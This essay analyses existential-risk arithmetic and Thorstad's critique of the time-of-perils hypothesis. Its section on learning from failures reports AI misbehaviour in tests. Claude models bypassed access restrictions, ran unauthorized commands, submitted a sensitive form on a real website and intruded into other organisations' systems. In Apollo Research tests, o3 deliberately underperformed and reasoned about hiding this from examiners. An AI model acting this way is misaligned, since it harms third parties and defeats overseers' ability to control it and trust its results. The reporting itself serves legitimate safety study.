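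It is hard to decide when to go through a dangerous transition that would also end a state risk. Suppose the state risk is 0.1% a year and the transition has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. Waiting ten years adds about a 1% chance of catastrophe from the state risk, so the delay is worthwhile only if it brings the transition risk below about 9.1%. On these numbers, a decade of moderately useful safety research would justify the wait.

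In the interview with Wiblin, Ord argued for a moratorium on superintelligence but accepted that it could backfire. Computing power might accumulate during the ban, or many developers might get to just below the threshold, ready to race when it ended. Sandberg also lists this build-up of hardware among the factors that could make the danger of a transition depend on when it happens. If delay makes the eventual transition more dangerous, the calculation can favor an earlier one.

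There is a good case against treating AI as a single transition, because each more capable system may be a transition of its own. Controlling a system slightly smarter than its developers doesn't prove that the same methods will work on one that is far smarter. If ten such steps each carry a 10% risk, the cumulative risk is 65%. Over a long series of steps with equal risk, the total rises steadily, as it does with a state risk. If the first step carries a 10% risk and the risk then halves with each new generation, the total stays below 19% however many generations follow.

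Some risk may persist even after a successful transition. People could still misuse a well-behaved system, and somebody would have to keep it under control, which Yampolskiy thinks can't go on forever. Sandberg also expects new technologies to add both state risks and further transitions. It seems wrong either to repeat Ord's one in ten every century or to drop it to zero after the first. The right number for later centuries depends on what the first superintelligent systems are like, which nobody knows yet.

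### Learning from failures

For AI systems already in use, the risk can also fall because people notice failures and fix them. Suppose a system fails once in 1,000 uses, and one failure in a hundred is unrecoverable. If nobody fixes anything, a million uses produce about 1,000 failures, and at least one unrecoverable failure is almost certain. Now suppose the operators notice every recoverable failure and halve the failure rate each time. The average wait for the next failure doubles after each fix, from 1,000 uses to 2,000, then 4,000, and so on, so a million uses produce only about ten failures. The chance that at least one of them is unrecoverable is a little under 10%.

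The cumulative risk still tends to 1 in this example, because failures never stop completely. But it reaches 50% only after about 69 failures, which would take around 6 × 10²³ uses at this pace. The slow pace depends on operators noticing failures as well as fixing them. If they notice only one failure in ten, the same million uses bring about 65 failures, and the chance that at least one is unrecoverable is close to 50%.

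*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) builds this kind of correction into the approval of AI systems. A developer argues that the risk of catastrophe is acceptably low for a limited period of use, and auditors withdraw the approval if new evidence undermines the argument.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes failures that led to a restriction. Claude, its AI model, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It also worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Southern (2026) reports in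 *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

Cutting off web access lowers the risk during those evaluations because Claude can't reach the websites it might misuse. But it doesn't make Claude less inclined to work around restrictions, so the failure rate could be unchanged wherever Claude still has web access.

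Other incidents at Anthropic show how long it can take to notice a failure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the cases and reported them on 30 July. The search missed the fourth case, from January. Anthropic found it only in August, after it prepared transcripts to share with METR and came across a set that the search had overlooked, so nobody could learn from the case for seven months. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts then found nothing else as serious.

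The four cases also had a common cause. One outside partner had built all the tests, and a misconfiguration connected Claude to the open internet, although its instructions described a simulation without internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and that a disclosure by OpenAI prompted its investigation. Anthropic then paused some tests and added checks that the environment is sealed, along with monitoring that can intervene during a test. Because a shared fault like this one could have caused many failures, fixing it can prevent many at once.

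Failures may get harder to notice as models improve. On *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, Ord described tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which OpenAI's o3 had information that doing too well at a task would prevent its release. The model sometimes did badly on purpose, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to hide this from the examiners. Researchers caught it because they could read that reasoning. If a more capable model hid its failures better, its measured failure rate would fall while its real failure rate stayed the same.

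Developers have to learn from failures that can be repaired, which helps prevent unrecoverable failures if the two kinds have the same causes. A company that fixes a hundred cases of Claude submitting the wrong form has probably made that mistake rarer, but it may have learned very little about how a much more capable system would behave given a real chance to take control.

A new model also has a new failure rate that nobody has measured. If correction holds the unrecoverable risk from each model, over its whole time in use, to 0.5%, then releasing two new models a year leads to a 39% cumulative risk over fifty years. For the sum of the risks from an unlimited number of models to stay finite, the risk per model has to keep falling, even as the models become more capable.

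## David Thorstad's critique of the time of perils

If humanity survives as long as the Earth stays habitable, almost everyone who will ever live has yet to be born. In 2013 the philosopher Nick Bostrom concluded from this that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least as much as saving a hundred million lives. Longtermists, who think the far future should weigh heavily in decisions made today, often combine claims like this with high estimates of present risk, such as Ord's one in six.

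The philosopher David Thorstad argues that a high estimate of the risk fits badly with the great value longtermists put on reducing it. If the risk is high and stays high, humanity probably has only a few centuries left, and preventing one catastrophe mostly lets people survive until the next one. Thorstad accepts the compounding formula and relies on it throughout, but he disputes how much reducing the risk is worth.

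### What a dangerous future is worth

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad starts with a Simple Model that he takes from Ord. Every century humanity survives has the same value v, every century carries the same risk r, and extinction ends all value. Humanity gets the value of the third century only if it survives three centuries in a row, so the expected value of the future, including this century, is

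v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

That is 4v at a risk of 20% per century and 999v at 0.1%.

Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and changes nothing later. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for later ones, or v/r in total. The gain is therefore fr × v/r = fv, which doesn't depend on r. Halving the risk is worth half a century of human life, whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, and even eliminating this century's risk entirely is worth only v. When the risk is higher, the same fractional cut is more likely to save humanity, but the expected future it saves is shorter.

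The case for reducing risk looks even weaker at high risk levels when the cut is measured in percentage points. Removing one point is worth 0.05v when the risk is 20% and 0.5v when it is 2%.

Even a fraction of v can be large. Cutting the risk of extinction from 20% to 18% would save about 160 million of today's eight billion people in expectation, and Thorstad accepts that some work on existential risk may be worth its cost even if we count only the benefits to people alive today. But the Simple Model gives no reason to prefer a one-in-a-trillion reduction in risk to lifting several people out of poverty.

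Assuming that the future gets better over time helps less than one might expect. If the value of a century grows in proportion to its number, a 10% cut in a 20% risk is worth 0.5v. If the value grows with the square of the number, the cut is worth 4.5v. With squared growth and a risk of only 0.2%, the same 10% cut is worth 49,950v. Lowering the risk in every future century at once doesn't help much either. If the risk starts at 20%, a permanent 10% cut is worth 0.56v and a permanent 90% cut is worth 45v.

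### Bostrom's hundred million lives

Thorstad (2023) applies this reasoning to Bostrom's figure in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth at any one time for another billion years, which makes 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. A millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) of that is a hundred million lives.

The multiplication works only if 10⁻⁸ is a change in the cumulative risk over the whole billion years. People alive today can mostly affect the risk in their own century and perhaps a few after it. If the risk per century, r, is constant, a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting ten million centuries requires (1 − r)^10,000,000 = 10⁻⁸, so even that small chance requires r to be no more than about 1.8 in a million. (The working paper prints 1.6.) That is some 90,000 times lower than Ord's estimate for this century, so a tiny change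 in cumulative risk can require an enormous change in the risk per century.

At a constant risk of 20% a century, humanity's chance of lasting a billion years is about 10^(−969,100). Cutting only this century's risk to 18% multiplies that chance by 1.025, which leaves it close to zero.

Thorstad also reworks a published estimate of the cost-effectiveness of biosecurity. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological extinction by 1%, and assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. In their most favourable case, the cost is 12.5 cents per year of life saved. If the total risk from all causes is 20% a century, the cost rises to $50, because something else will probably kill the people biosecurity saved. If the spending lowers the risk in only one century, the cost rises to $250. Thorstad's benchmark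 for good global health charities is about $100.

All of this depends on the risk staying high. If surviving this century would make humanity safe for a billion years, a 10⁻⁸ cut in this century's risk would add about 10⁻⁸ to the chance of surviving that whole period, and Bostrom's multiplication would be right.

### What a short peril changes

The time of perils hypothesis is the view that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there if humanity survives. The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. Thorstad models it as a risk r for N centuries, followed by a much lower constant risk. Let V be the value of the safe future that begins after the peril. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

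fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × V.

The part before the plus sign is the gain during the peril, which can't exceed fv. The rest is the extra chance of surviving this century, times the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries, times the value of the safe future. With a 20% risk during the peril, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth:

| Later risk per century | N = 2 centuries | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
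|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

(A sentence in the preprint gives 160 for a two-century peril followed by a 0.1% risk, but the formula and Thorstad's own table give 16.)

So the peril has to be short and the later risk very low. Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20% chance of death on each day of a weekend with someone who faces it on each day of a year. It makes sense for the first person to put great effort into surviving the weekend. The second person is unlikely to survive the year and would do better to enjoy the time left.

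If the peril is short, though, a high present risk makes reducing it more valuable. With a two-century peril and a later risk of 0.1%, the same 10% cut is worth 16v if the present risk is 20% and 2v if it is 2%. Thorstad's result that pessimism about risk weakens the case for reducing it holds for people who expect the danger to last, and Ord does not expect that.

### Reasons to expect the risk to fall

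Pessimists usually say risk is high because technology has given people new ways to destroy themselves. Future technology will be more powerful, so it seems the risk should keep rising. Thorstad considers three reasons it might fall instead.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Ord compares humanity to an adolescent and says it still has to acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity. Thorstad complains that neither says much about why this should happen or how it would reduce the risk by so much. If the world united, its government would have twenty times as many people to protect as a country with 5% of the world's population, and so at most twenty times as much reason to reduce the risk. For India and China, which each hold more than 15%, the factor is below seven. The hypothesis requires the risk to fall by a much larger factor. But this calculation seems too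 pessimistic about unity, because it counts only the extra motive to reduce the risk. A united world would also have no rival countries to fight a nuclear war or race each other to build AI.

Thorstad ranks the economic argument for a time of perils among the best. In a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, consumption raises existential risk and spending on safety lowers it. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their welfare and they have more to lose from a catastrophe, so they move resources into safety. The risk rises, then falls towards zero. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve and have proposed a similar one for pollution.

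Thorstad objects that engineered pandemics and rogue AI come from new technology and have little to do with consumption. Safety technology can be dangerous too. A system that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it, and Ord thinks research on such systems would do more harm than good. Aschenbrenner also assumes that society spends the optimal amount on safety, but in practice each country would rather let others pay.

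Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, replied with a new model in which technology raises the risk directly. The hazard rate is

δ = cA^α x^β,

where A is the level of technology, x is the share of possible consumption that society keeps instead of giving it up for safety, and c, α and β are positive constants. At first people are poor enough that giving up nothing is the best policy, so the hazard rate rises with technology. Later they give up more and more, and it can fall.

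Whether the hazard rate falls fast enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. If γ is above 1, the hazard rate eventually falls exponentially and humanity has some chance of surviving forever. At exactly 1 it falls only as 1/t, and below 1 it levels off above zero, so in both cases catastrophe is eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, a typical figure in macroeconomics. In their example, the risk today is 0.1% a year and peaks in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of never suffering a catastrophe of its own making. In the long run, the hazard rate halves only about every 170 years, so a good chance of survival doesn't require the sudden drop in Thorstad's table.

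This answers the objection that technology drives the risk, but it answers the other two less well. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is larger than α, so a society can always lower the risk by holding its consumption steady and putting all the gains from new technology into safety. That may be false if safety technology creates enough danger of its own, as in the asteroid example. They also assume that a single planner chooses policy for the whole world. Their result therefore requires countries to act as one, though it doesn't require much concern for distant generations, because the planner can be as impatient as any real government.

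The last of the three reasons is space settlement, which would stop a single disaster from killing everyone. Thorstad agrees that it would protect against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at only one in 10,000 a century. Thorstad doubts that a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth would be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists". Settlements many light years apart might be safer, since they could have years to prepare for a catastrophe spreading from elsewhere, but Thorstad expects them to take many millennia to establish. At a risk of 20% a century, humanity has about a 1% chance of lasting two millennia.

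### AI as a way out of the peril

In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside another argument, that AI itself could end the time of perils, for example by putting civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage every other risk. He says this raises questions too hard to deal with in one paper. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) had likewise limited its claim to arguments that don't appeal to AI. That is a big omission, because AI accounts for more than half of Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential risk, and a system powerful enough to destroy humanity might also be able to protect it.

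Matthew Rendall fills this gap in two posts from April 2024. In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, he shares some of Thorstad's pessimism and suspects that without "a real game-changer, in the long run we're stuffed". In the follow-up, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, he argues that AI could be the game-changer. Superintelligence may be a transition risk, or it may turn out to be impossible, in which case the risk never existed. And if a benign superintelligence gained a permanent advantage over all competitors, it might suppress the other risks for good.

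Even if AI is a transition risk, reducing this century's risk has astronomical value only if the other risks also fall close to zero. If the AI part of Ord's estimate disappears after this century and the other risks continue at about 7.4% a century, the future is worth about 11v instead of 5v, and a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 0.23v instead of 0.1v. Rendall gives a 5% or 10% chance that something, whether AI, space settlement or an unforeseen development, will secure humanity's long-term survival. If the chance is 5% and survival means a billion years as good as the present, a 10% cut in a one-in-six risk this century would be worth about 10,000v.

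When a reader asked why the figure was 5% rather than 0.5% or 50%, Rendall replied that it was "just my subjective judgement".

### How much a small credence can do

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell thinks even a modest credence is enough. In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025), he argues that people who are deeply uncertain about the future should not calculate the stakes from the most plausible model alone. A 1% chance that the stakes are extremely high makes them high in expectation, unless equally extreme bad outcomes cancel it out.

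If the peril lasts two centuries at 20% risk per century, and the risk then falls to one in ten million per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 160,000v. Under the Simple Model, where the risk stays at 20% forever, the same cut is worth 0.1v. Someone who gives the first scenario a 1% chance and the second a 99% chance should value the cut at about 1,600v. The first scenario adds less than 0.1v to the cut's expected value only if its probability is below about one in 1.6 million.

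Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, calls this kind of reply the "nontrivial probability gambit". He argues that it is easy to invent scenarios with enormous stakes, and that most of them deserve almost no credence. His example is the "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. He would give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The versions of the time of perils hypothesis that make the future most valuable combine several strong claims: risk is now 10–20% a century, it will fall within a few centuries, it will fall by four or five orders of magnitude, and it will then stay low without exception for perhaps a billion years. Without a detailed argument, Thorstad sees no obvious reason to give this combination a probability of 1%, or even 10⁻¹⁵.

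He also warns against making the same reply repeatedly. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog does so in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, assuming a 10% chance that near-zero risk is achievable and a 10% chance that nothing else kills humanity first. These assumptions make reducing the risk 100 times less valuable, which hardly matters if the future could hold 10⁵² people. With numbers that large, expected value can remain large after many such discounts. But some philosophers think people should ignore extremely small probabilities, and Thorstad cites a threshold of 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ from Bradley Monton. Eight independent 1% chances multiply to 10⁻¹⁶, which is below that threshold.

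Chappell answered in the comments that Thorstad had misread the post, which explained how expected value works and used the 1% only as an illustration. Chappell objected that Thorstad had called the hypothesis "probably false" and the arguments for it "inconclusive", as though that were enough to threaten the longtermist case. Thorstad replied that academic readers already understand uncertainty, and that he leaves probabilities out of his papers because his arguments don't establish any particular number.

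Chappell is right that showing the time of perils hypothesis to be unlikely isn't enough to show that reducing risk has modest value, because that would require its probability to be tiny. Thorstad is also right that even a 1% probability needs an argument. The exchange doesn't settle what the probability is, and by the end they disagree mainly about who has to argue for a number. Chappell finds Thorstad's confidence implausible, and quotes him as calling the idea that superintelligent AI might radically improve safety "gag-inducingly counterintuitive". The remark expresses Thorstad's opinion of an argument his paper set aside, but doesn't refute it.

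David Mathers, another commenter, gives a better reason to take the time of perils more seriously than the time of carols: people generally don't want humanity to die and will probably keep working to prevent it, while hardly anyone wants endless carols. This is evidence, though wanting humanity to survive hasn't kept today's risk low.

The risk also doesn't have to fall as suddenly as Thorstad's list suggests. A commenter on *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* noted that the future stays enormously valuable even if the risk in century n falls only in proportion to 1/n. Extinction is still certain over unlimited time, but if the risk starts at one in six, the expected number of centuries that humanity survives is infinite. If we count only the next billion years, a 10% cut in this century's risk would be worth about 14,500v. The risk would fall gradually and still be 1.7% in the tenth century.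 But it would have to keep falling for millions of centuries, and Thorstad could fairly ask why it would.
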